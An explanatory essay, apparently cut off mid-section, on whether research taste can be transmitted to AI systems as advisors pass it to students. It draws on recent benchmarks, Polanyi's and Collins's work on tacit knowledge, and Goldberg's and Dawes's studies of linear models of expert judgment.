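# Can research taste be transmitted to AI systems the way advisors pass it to students?

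## What research taste is and what passing it on would mean

Research taste is judgment about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them when no rule gives the answer. By the usual account, doctoral students learn it from an advisor over several years. Whether an AI system could learn it the same way has become a practical question, because language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now do much of the rest of research. Working as agents, which use software tools without a person directing each step, they search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft papers. People still make most of the choices about what to work on. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of the agents inside four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make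 budget decisions.

Suppose a student is studying why language models confidently state falsehoods, and she brings her advisor three one-page proposals. The first would apply an existing measure of confidence to eight newer models. The second would train a model on text in which writers admit doubt, to see whether it becomes more careful. The third would look for questions that a model gets right in English but wrong in Portuguese, and compare its confidence in the two languages. Within a minute, the advisor crosses out the first two and tells her to start on the third. When she asks why, he says that the survey is "just a table" and that the training run "won't tell you anything", and he shrugs when she presses him further.

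The survey would work, but it is a poor choice of problem because nobody would do anything differently afterwards. The doubt training addresses a decent question with a bad experiment, since text in which writers admit doubt also differs from other text in subject and style, and any of those differences could make the model more careful. Interpretation begins only once there are results. If the model turned out to be two points less confident in Portuguese, the student would want to write it up, while the advisor would ask whether the difference appears again in a second run.

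Taste is different from technique, such as being good at training models or at programming. The machine-learning researcher Chris Olah, who makes this distinction in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, thinks taste is probably the harder of the two to develop. It is hard partly because so much of it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. The advisor gave three verdicts but little of his reasoning. A critique, meaning a judgment given with its reasons, would have left the student with more to work from, but the advisor may not have been able to give one.

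Scenes like this are sometimes planned. The first exercise in *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) is to write down a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Testing an idea properly can take months, so a researcher can learn about her taste this way only a few times a year. A mentor's rating is a worse signal than an experiment, but the researcher can get fifty ratings in an afternoon.

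### Judging and proposing

In the advisor's office, the student proposed and the advisor judged. These are separate abilities, and a person can have one without much of the other. The essay *Developing taste*, by a researcher who supervises students, counts only judging as taste and compares someone who has it to a music producer or food critic who could not make what they judge. It also notes that such a critic can say a piece of work is bad without being able to say how to fix it.

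*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both abilities and gives each a formula. It defines the potential impact of a paper p as I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + …, where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations the paper receives in year t and E marks the expected value. A model's judging ability is the share of paper pairs, matched for field and date, in which it picks the paper with the larger I. Its proposing ability is the average I of the ideas it produces from a starting paper. Proposing ability is harder to measure because a new idea, unlike an old paper, has no citation count until somebody does the work and publishes it, so Tong and colleagues had to ask three other language models which ideas looked more promising.

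Kanke tested both abilities in the same systems. Six models, working alone or as teams, each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments in sets of five. They ranked each set before any experiment ran, and a separate agent then attempted every experiment. Three language models audited whether each experiment was sound and valuable, and two others judged its novelty by searching the literature for close prior work. By their combined verdicts, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new, so the models could propose good experiments. Their rankings were less impressive. The top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first experiment proposed in the set.

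That comparison is a harder test than it looks, because a model may well write down its best idea first, and the order would then already reflect some judgment. The ranking also had no effect on which experiments ran, and the models had that information. The auditors were models too, and two of them were among the six under study. The result still gives a reason to test the two halves of taste separately.

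### One word, several definitions

The broadest definition of research taste appears in the advice that experienced researchers write for new ones. It covers the intuitions behind every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to pursue and which finding to put at the centre of the paper. Olah's 2021 definition is much narrower, roughly the ability to choose good problems. Tong and colleagues include only what bears on long-term impact, though they say taste may involve more, such as judging whether an experimental design is feasible. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They test only the last two, on problems they set themselves.

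These differences affect whether a given model counts as having taste. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a strong judge by Tong and colleagues' definition. Shown two papers, it picked the more cited one 81.6% of the time. They counted an answer only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the papers. Jaffe and Sherburn instead score a model by how much computing time it needs to match the best human expert on a task, and on that measure GPT-5.4 was about a fifth as efficient as the expert.

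Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 does well on the measure where GPT-5.4 did badly. Jaffe and Sherburn put it at 1.29 times the expert's efficiency, but the margin of error (0.69 to 2.33) is wide enough that "about level" is the fair reading. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Opus 5 did little better than chance, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The two papers also cover different subjects, so their different definitions of taste don't account for the whole gap. Even so, someone who read only one of them would get the wrong idea of what Opus 5 can do.

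A definition also needs a standard of correctness, and there is more disagreement about this. Citations are a proxy for the judgment of a whole field. The *IdeaTaste* benchmark (2026) also uses the field as its standard, but it scores proposals that models write from the literature up to 2025 by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. The models' proposals used the communities' tasks and methods but rarely matched their concrete approaches.

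*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models choose the same next step for a project as its authors. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models a project's goal and results, with two possible next steps, one from the authors and one borrowed from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. Ten people who saw a subset of the pairs, each in one order only, chose it 61.1% of the time. Trehan and Chopra decline to call the authors' choices correct, and they are right to be careful, because matching those choices doesn't require taste. A crude rule that always picked the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have matched the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models.

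The standard can also be one researcher's judgment. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat taste as the way a researcher turns assessments such as "novel" or "widely applicable" into a preference. They collected 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms and found that some had opposite preferences between the same two proposals. If good researchers can disagree like this, learning one researcher's taste differs from learning what the field will reward.

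### How a language model learns

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next word in a text. In pretraining, the model makes predictions across an enormous amount of text, and after each one the weights are adjusted to make the actual next word more likely. This text includes a great many published papers but far fewer of the proposals that advisors rejected, because people rarely publish those.

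Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected examples. A lab that wanted a model to imitate the advisor might collect a few thousand student proposals with his comments and train the model to produce his comment on each proposal. This requires good comments to imitate, and an advisor who shrugs instead of explaining his judgment provides few of them.

Learning from preferences requires less of the advisor, who only has to say which of two proposals is better, without explaining why. Developers use a collection of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which option the advisor would choose. They then use the reward model to score the first model's output. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings of ideas and uses it to steer the model that generates ideas for that researcher. The drawback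 of this approach is that the model learns from the reward model's predictions of the advisor's judgment, including any errors in them.

The scoring step uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training adjusts it towards what earned a higher score. In the version Tong and colleagues use, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight earn a 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from a checker, such as a known answer or a set of software tests. As Tong and colleagues point out, judging science and generating ideas have no such checker, so the score has to come from a person's preferences, citation counts, or the result of running the experiment.

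A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and either add examples of the advisor's verdicts to the prompt or, as Fan and colleagues do, revise a written set of scoring rules that the model consults.

### What would count as passing it on

A teacher has transmitted research taste when a learner judges new cases better than they would have without that teacher's instruction. The cases must be new because a student could recite the advisor's verdicts on three proposals from memory and still be unable to judge a fourth.

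The comparison with an untaught learner rules out progress that would have happened anyway. The student would learn something from four years of failed experiments even without her advisor's help. Models also improve without such teaching. Jaffe and Sherburn note that scores on their test may be rising because models' general ability is growing, without any company training directly for experimental taste. If a lab fine-tuned this year's model on an advisor's notes and compared it with last year's model, it would see a gain and could easily attribute it to the notes.

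Copying a teacher's habits is harder to catch. Suppose an advisor dislikes surveys of existing models and rejects nearly all of them. A student who learned only "no surveys" would agree with him most of the time, even on new proposals, but would be wrong when the field needed a survey. Baig and colleagues saw something close to this when they gave models examples of researchers' preferences before asking them to judge. The examples raised accuracy for some models but not others, and the models' written justifications often relied on shortcuts such as checking which techniques a researcher liked. A convincing test therefore needs cases where following the habit and using good judgment would lead to different answers.

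The word "improve" causes trouble of its own, because the teacher may be wrong. *Developing taste* describes learning as copying someone else's standard, producing work to fit it and bringing the work back to see how good the copy was, and then warns that the standard may not be the right one. Olah tells researchers to ask how their community's taste has been mistaken over the last few years, since advisors and collaborators shape so much of their own. One reply he collected, from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, goes further: most of Szegedy's research errors, in hindsight, came from listening to the criticisms of respected mentors. (Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias.)

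So agreement with the teacher is not enough. Fan and colleagues come close to the criterion by using a particular teacher and comparisons the system had not seen, but they measure only whether the system predicts that researcher's preferences. Testing whether anyone's judgment improved requires a standard independent of the teacher's opinion, such as how the projects turned out or what other experts think of them.

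There are four main views on whether an AI system could meet this criterion. The first is that taste is tacit and passes only through shared work, so a model that never works alongside a researcher will miss most of it. The second is that a model can learn researchers' taste without an apprenticeship, from the record of past decisions in citations, reviews and publications. The third is that taste comes from running experiments and seeing the results, so a teacher is largely unnecessary. The fourth is that researchers' tastes have too little in common for there to be a shared taste to pass on.

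## The view that taste is tacit and passes only through shared work

The idea that researchers pick up their judgment by working beside someone who already has it comes mainly from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a leading physical chemist who later turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with the example of riding a bicycle. People can ride one without knowing how they stay upright, or with a completely wrong idea of how they do it. A rider leaning at angle θ and moving at speed v stays up by steering along a curve of radius r, where 1/r = g tan θ / v² and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Polanyi gave a version of this rule in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and pointed out that people can't learn to ride from it.

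Rules that people can state still have some use. In a passage that Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) reproduces, Polanyi calls them maxims. He says they can guide someone who already has practical knowledge of the art but "cannot replace this knowledge". "Pick problems where the answer would change what people do" is a maxim of this kind. The student with three proposals could have known it and still not seen that it ruled out her survey.

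Polanyi thought tacit knowledge passes by imitation. *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, in Veritas Journal, reprints a passage in which he says that an apprentice who watches and copies a master absorbs the craft's rules without noticing, including rules the master couldn't state. The apprentice has to trust the master, because the apprentice can't check a method that the master can't explain. Learning this way also means copying the master's mistakes.

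*The Republic of Science* (1962) applies the idea to research. Polanyi describes a scientist looking for a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy, and judging its importance by other scientists' standards of plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject) and originality. Plausibility favours conformity while originality favours dissent, and Polanyi offers no formula for trading them off. As an example of this judgment, he describes experiments Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, which appeared to show hydrogen atoms passing impossibly large energies to a metal wire. When Polanyi asked physicists about them, they shrugged. They couldn't find anything wrong with the experiments, but they didn't believe the results or think them worth repeating, and Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by ignoring them. He concludes that nobody can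 fully formulate the methods of science, and "hence" that they can be passed on only as an art is, from master to apprentice.

Researchers still describe taste in much the same way. Rowe, in *Research taste*, calls it the ability to recognise what matters before you can fully explain why, and thinks people learn it partly by watching researchers who have it.

The historian Thomas Kuhn is the other authority usually cited for this view. Milavec (1993) quotes Polanyi welcoming an early paper of Kuhn's on how far research depends on commitment to established beliefs, though the two never really worked together. In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argues that students learn a science from exemplars, which are problems with accepted solutions. A physics student may know Newton's law f = ma by heart and still not know how to apply it. The law becomes mg = m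 d²s/dt² for a falling body and mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt² for a pendulum, and knowing f = ma isn't enough to get her from one to the other. After enough worked problems, she starts to see new situations as being like old ones. Kuhn thinks this is the main thing students learn from the exercises, and that they couldn't learn it from rules.

Kuhn gives this view less support than people tend to assume. His exemplars show that learners need cases as well as rules, but they don't show that learners need a master, because they are printed in textbooks and a student can work through many of them alone.

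### Lasers and crystals

Polanyi mostly argued from examples. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, went to laboratories and asked how scientists had learned to do something difficult. *The TEA Set* (1974) is about the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each for the names of others. To check the list, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications and searched the literature, and he found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

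The laser suited Collins's study because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded. Several people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, and none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built a laser.

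Often nobody knew which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory tried this and could not overcome the difficulties. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

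This is good evidence that the existing papers weren't enough, but weaker evidence that no paper could have been. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian one told Collins that a published article was always enough to prove they had done it but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A far more detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers, came out later. When Collins was writing, an American university was trying to build a laser from it, and had started by phoning the people who wrote it. Collins also concedes that his case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the skill showed in visible equipment. Building a laser is a matter of technique, so the case bears on taste only by analogy.

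His second study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), gets closer. It follows an attempt to repeat a Russian measurement. A material's Q, or quality factor, reflects how long it rings after someone strikes it, and gravitational-wave detectors need mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, while nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week he and the Glasgow team measured a Q of more than 100 million.

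Some of what the Glasgow team learned was craft. Checkhov hung the crystal on fine silk thread, which he sometimes greased by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. The team copied him, and their notebooks began to record whose grease was on the thread. But their leader thought the main lesson was patience. The team used to accept a value of Q if several runs in a morning gave it. Checkhov would spend days changing the set-up by tiny amounts before he believed such a value. This is a judgment about what a result means, so it counts as research taste, and the team learned it by watching him.

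They could perhaps have learned some of it from a page of advice. Collins himself gives one reason for patience, which is that energy can leak out of the apparatus in many ways but can hardly get in unnoticed, so a falsely low reading is much more likely than a falsely high one. He recommends that papers report how many attempts a measurement took, because the usual style makes the work look effortless. Working with the Russians also wasn't the only way to get a high Q. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had replicated the result independently, using tungsten wire.

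### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it goes unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, have no room for it in a paper or don't realise anyone needs to be told. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne give an example from the TEA laser. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had learned from a successful group mounted it upside down above the top electrode, because that was how the group did it. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low. Builders could copy the arrangement without understanding inductance, and the explanation became widely known only later.

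Much of research taste looks relational. The advisor's objection to the doubt-training experiment fits in a sentence, and he may have left it unsaid because it seemed obvious. A model could learn such things once someone wrote them down. Collins and Thorne reply that research always produces new unspoken knowledge at the frontier, which people write down later. If so, a model trained on text would have somewhat outdated taste, which is a lesser problem than having none. The *IdeaTaste* result fits this account, since models working from the literature up to 2025 rarely matched the concrete approaches of 2026. But the models would also have done poorly if nobody could have predicted those approaches.

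Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as in balancing on a bicycle or a Glasgow physicist's feel for how much grease on a thread is enough. Collins sees no barrier in principle to machines here, since a machine can apply a balancing formula much faster than a person can. Little of research taste is somatic. The body might matter for judging whether a delicate bench experiment is practical, but it hardly matters in fields where experiments run on computers.

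Collective tacit knowledge is the hard case. According to Collins, it belongs to a society and individuals draw on it. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins compares these individuals to parasites. Cycling in traffic, unlike balancing, requires collective knowledge because a cyclist has to know what drivers expect, which varies from city to city. The advisor's dislike of surveys is similar, because whether he is right depends on what the field already has and still lacks.

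Collins tested a judgment of this kind on gravitational-wave physicists. He sent a small group of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. One called it "professionally done", but none wanted to study it further. Collins listed eight reasons, seven from the physicists and one from his own understanding of how scientists learn where to look. For example, the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, the paper's citations were incestuous, and it read like a typical cranky attack on relativity.

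Collins and Thorne describe these criteria as almost entirely tacit, which is odd because the physicists put most of them into words. Their better point is that applying a criterion can require knowing a threshold. For example, a rule against too much self-citation is useless to someone who doesn't know how much is too much, and they admit that their own paper, which cites Collins constantly, might break it. But a learner with enough examples can estimate a threshold without anyone stating it.

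The boundaries between these kinds of tacit knowledge are also not firm. In Taber's summary of the book, collective knowledge includes the craft knowledge that laboratories pass on by exchanging staff, while Collins and Thorne use the TEA laser to illustrate relational knowledge. The classification matters because people can eventually write down relational knowledge.

### The argument about AI

Applied to language models, the view comes to this:

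1. A language model learns about research from what researchers have written.
2. Researchers' taste is not in what they have written.
3. A learner cannot work out taste from writing that does not contain it.
4. So a language model does not acquire taste.

The claim that models learn from writing is roughly true of pretraining, but this is current practice, and developers could change it. A laboratory could record its meetings or have its senior researchers correct a model's proposals every week. Collins and Thorne accept that human trainers can already feed parts of spoken discussion into a model by hand.

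The claim that taste is missing from the written record is more plausible. If the student's Portuguese experiment works, she will publish it, and the paper won't mention the two proposals her advisor crossed out. Abandoned projects also go unpublished, along with the reasons for abandoning them. A model therefore learns from what researchers chose but from little of what they turned down. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, an essay by a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, explains that this is a handicap because taste is the ability to tell things apart, and it sharpens when a great example sits beside a merely competent one.

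But the written record includes many forgettable papers as well as great ones. Collins and Thorne themselves remark that other scientists rarely or never cite most of what appears in journals. A model can compare these papers with the influential ones, and people who train models on publication decisions and citations start from this comparison. It misses the ideas abandoned in an advisor's office, which are probably worse on average than those that reached a journal. The essay also suggests that readers can recover some of what authors silently discarded by trying to define the objects or choose a line of attack before looking at the author's version, and then comparing the two.

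The third claim does most of the work, and it is the weakest. It is also the step that Polanyi's "hence" passes over.

### Knowing how, and learning from cases

Philosophers have challenged this view by asking what kind of knowledge a skill is. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. If acting intelligently required consulting a fact first, then consulting that fact intelligently would require consulting another, and nobody could ever begin to act. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people routinely act on facts without consulting them. Somebody who knows that turning the knob opens the door just turns the knob. On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. This is knowledge of a fact,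 grasped in a practical way that the rider may not be able to describe.

If Stanley and Williamson are right, text might convey taste even if taste is a skill and text holds only facts. But the advisor would know a fact such as "this is how to tell a good proposal from a bad one", where "this" refers to something he does and can't describe, so writing that sentence down would teach the student nothing. The dispute over knowing how therefore leaves open whether a model can learn taste from text.

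A stronger, more practical objection is that one person's inability to state a rule does not stop another from inferring it from cases, as Polanyi's apprentice does. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi illustrates his claim that "we can know more than we can tell" with people's ability to pick out a familiar face among thousands without knowing how they do it. In *Logic of Tacit Inference*, he treats scientific insight as an extension of ordinary perception. Machines have turned out to be good at learning perception. Face-recognition software works because developers trained it on large numbers of photographs, and nobody had to write down the rule first.

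Polanyi therefore needs another reason why the cases must come from working alongside a master, and Collins's studies suggest one. A learner who has only the finished product may copy the wrong features of it. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up. Baig and colleagues found a similar problem in models, which often relied on shortcuts in their justifications even after seeing examples of researchers' preferences. In a shared laboratory, the expert can watch the learner's attempts and correct something that neither of them would have thought to mention. The Glasgow team, for example, had been hanging their crystals on long threads like those in a full-sized detector, while Checkhov used very short ones, which made it much easier to avoid losing energy to the thread.

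This is a good argument for correcting a learner's attempts rather than only showing it finished work. It doesn't establish that the correction must happen in person or that the learner must be human.

### Collins's reply

Collins would say this treats taste as something an individual could extract from enough data. In 2024, writing about language models, Collins argued that human intelligence belongs to societies. Scientists learn what to take seriously by joining a small group of experts and talking with them, mostly face to face. Language models don't take part in these conversations, and Collins and Thorne point out that nobody invites them. The two think a model might arrive at similar judgments by chance from the statistics of written text, but that a purely statistical standard would reject every radical idea when it is new and almost nobody has written about it. Physicists try to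 leave room for exceptions. One who ignored the fringe paper volunteered that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein".

Language models pose a problem for Collins's favourite comparison, though. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he says that learning science is more like learning a language or culture than receiving bits of information. In the sapphire paper, he used speaking in well-formed phrases as an example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models learned to produce well-formed phrases mainly from text, so either some of this knowledge can pass without apprenticeship, or training on text is a kind of apprenticeship.

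Collins and Thorne accept that models have become fluent, which they attribute to what humans have written, but argue that models still fail on new kinds of question that nobody has discussed in writing. To test this, they changed the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, one of three boxes hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining box, which has a two-in-three chance of holding the car. They moved the game to the aftermath of an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025 they gave this version to 20 models, all of which advised switching. The ten people whose answers they counted all considered that the contestant might prefer the goat.

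The contrast is striking, but the test was small and the models are now old. Collins and Thorne also dropped four of their 14 human answers, two that disputed the original solution and two that gave only a verdict, with no sign that the person had thought about the goat. Repeating the same puzzle later would not settle the matter, because they predict that models will soon solve it and attribute this in advance to people discussing it online. A fairer test would use a new puzzle each time. Kanke's study is also some evidence against their view, since the models in it proposed many experiments that other models judged sound, valuable and new. A later paper in the same line of work, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information, which developers could do something about.

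Collins and Thorne also concede that machines could contribute at the research front of sciences they call hypernormal, such as molecular biology. In their account, these sciences have become so uniform that researchers agree on methods and assumptions by the end of the PhD, and progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles.

They also say that a language model could join a community such as gravitational-wave physics and learn from its conversation, but they doubt this would be enough. Collins has spent 45 years in that community and thinks he still lacks the general apprenticeship in physics that its members had before specialising. They expect a model to have the same gap, because people learn from a structured series of experiences and a model's exposure is haphazard. They also worry that a model learning from everyone's speech would lose the boundaries that small expert groups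 put around a discussion. However, a model would not start where Collins did, because its training data would probably include the textbooks and worked problems of a physics degree. It would still never have set up an experiment.

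## The view that taste can be learned from the record of past decisions

An advisor who can't explain his judgments still makes thousands of them over a career. A research field produces similar judgments when its journals accept or reject papers and its members choose which ones to cite. On this view, a statistical method can infer taste from enough of these decisions, without explanations or an apprenticeship.

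### Models of clinicians

Psychologists did this with simple arithmetic decades before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings. Clinicians at the time thought the difference lay in complicated patterns among the scores, which a simple formula should miss.

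Goldberg built a formula for each psychologist anyway, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁. He chose the weights that came closest to reproducing that psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. When he then checked both against the diagnoses, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 cases out of 29. The typical margin was small, a correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. But when he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

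The formula can be more accurate than the psychologist it copies, even though everything it learned about psychosis came from that psychologist, because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, and this variation can only make the ratings less accurate. The formula keeps the psychologist's general tendencies without the variation. It also leaves out anything subtle that a weighted sum can't express, so it beats the psychologist only when inconsistency adds more error than subtle judgment removes.

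Goldberg put this into an equation. If Δ is the formula's accuracy minus the psychologist's, then

Δ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ is how closely the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, Rₑ is how closely the best possible weighted sum reproduces the diagnoses, and G is the correlation between the formula's output and that sum. C measures the value of the psychologist's departures from the formula by correlating them with the best weighted sum's errors. For the average psychologist, C was 0.08, so the departures contained some insight. But the first term was about 0.07 and the second about 0.05, so the formula was still slightly more accurate than the psychologist.

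Consistency doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. A model of the advisor who dislikes surveys would reject them even more reliably than he does.

Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, questioned whether the formulas had learned much from the psychologists. Any formula is perfectly consistent, so a fair test compares theirs with one that has learned nothing from the judge. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes argued that even linear models with random weights beat real judges. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) sets out the evidence. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had chosen only whether each score should count for or against an outcome, then drawn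 the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times. On Goldberg's patients, these formulas reached an average correlation of 0.30, about the same as the models of the psychologists. Equal weights reached 0.34. In a study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the students. A model of the committee reached 0.25, random weights 0.39 and equal weights 0.48.

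The random formula stands in for the untaught learner, and by that comparison the experts had passed on little of their own weighting. They had contributed their knowledge of which facts mattered and in which direction. Dawes describes a 1972 study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The doctors' ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

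This limits what Goldberg's result can show about research taste, because a research proposal doesn't come with 11 scores attached. Most of the work of judging a proposal is noticing things about it, such as that a survey of eight models wouldn't change what anybody does, and a weighted sum can't be computed until somebody has noticed them. A language model reads the proposal itself, so it might learn what to notice as well as how to weigh it.

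### A joint verdict

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings was no more accurate, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best psychologist did better, at 0.39, but could be identified only by using the diagnoses.

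David Hume made a related proposal about art in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepted that people's preferences differ but held that the joint verdict of qualified judges sets a standard. Such judges have practice, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. Tong and colleagues use this idea to argue that scientific taste is more than personal preference, and they treat citations as the scientific community's verdict. Citations match Hume's verdict only loosely, since anyone who publishes can cite a paper, qualified or not, and some cite papers to disagree with them. But citations have the advantage that millions already exist.

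### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues built Scientific Judge by further training existing language models on pairs of papers. They started with 2.1 million preprints from before 2025 and matched papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because older papers have had longer to attract citations and some subfields cite more than others. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations, for example, would fail the second condition. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

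The model receives the titles, abstracts and dates of the two papers and has to pick the one with more citations. It writes out its reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the answer is right. Nobody tells the model what makes a paper good or grades its reasoning. In one example, a trained model chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because, according to its written reasoning, algorithms stay useful for longer while data methods change quickly.

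For the main test, Tong and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data and whose citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half the larger count. After training, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, but the difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 is too small to put the trained Qwen model clearly ahead. Qwen's gain over its own untrained version is more informative because it compares the same model with and without the training.

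Part of the gain may come from the scoring. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper in both orders, so a model that guessed at random would score 25% and one that always chose the first paper would score 0%. The smallest model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, and some of that increase must come from learning to answer consistently. Qwen3-30B started much higher, so it had less to gain this way.

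Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judgment carried over to other cases. These are the results for Qwen3-30B:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025, later than the training data | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
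| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The model's score also rose, from 69.6% to 81.4%, on papers that appeared after its base model was released, so it can't have done well on the 2025 papers simply by remembering them. However, the citation counts date from July 2026, so they cover at most about the first year and a half of a 2025 paper's life, while Tong and colleagues define impact over the whole of it.

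The peer-review result is the best evidence that the model learned more than how to count citations, because it never trained on reviewers' scores. But Tong and colleagues took the papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, with a typical gap of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. Telling an excellent paper from a terrible one takes less taste than choosing among three student proposals. Tong and colleagues also present the result for online attention as a sign that the judgment transfers, but a model that had learned only what is popular would improve on that test too.

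A version trained only on computer science also improved, from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. These gains are smaller than those from training on all fields, as one would expect if only some of what makes a paper influential is shared across fields.

### Learning from journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on which journals had published which work. They object to learning from citations because citations accumulate years after anyone decides whether an idea is worth pursuing, and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the author's connections.

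Gong and colleagues covered eight social sciences and sorted each field's journals into four tiers, which they called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They used a language model to reduce each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. They then fine-tuned other models to read a pitch and give the tier in one word. Each field had between about 2,100 and 5,600 training examples, and all eight fields together took about $80 in fees and 72 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. The test articles all appeared after June 2025.

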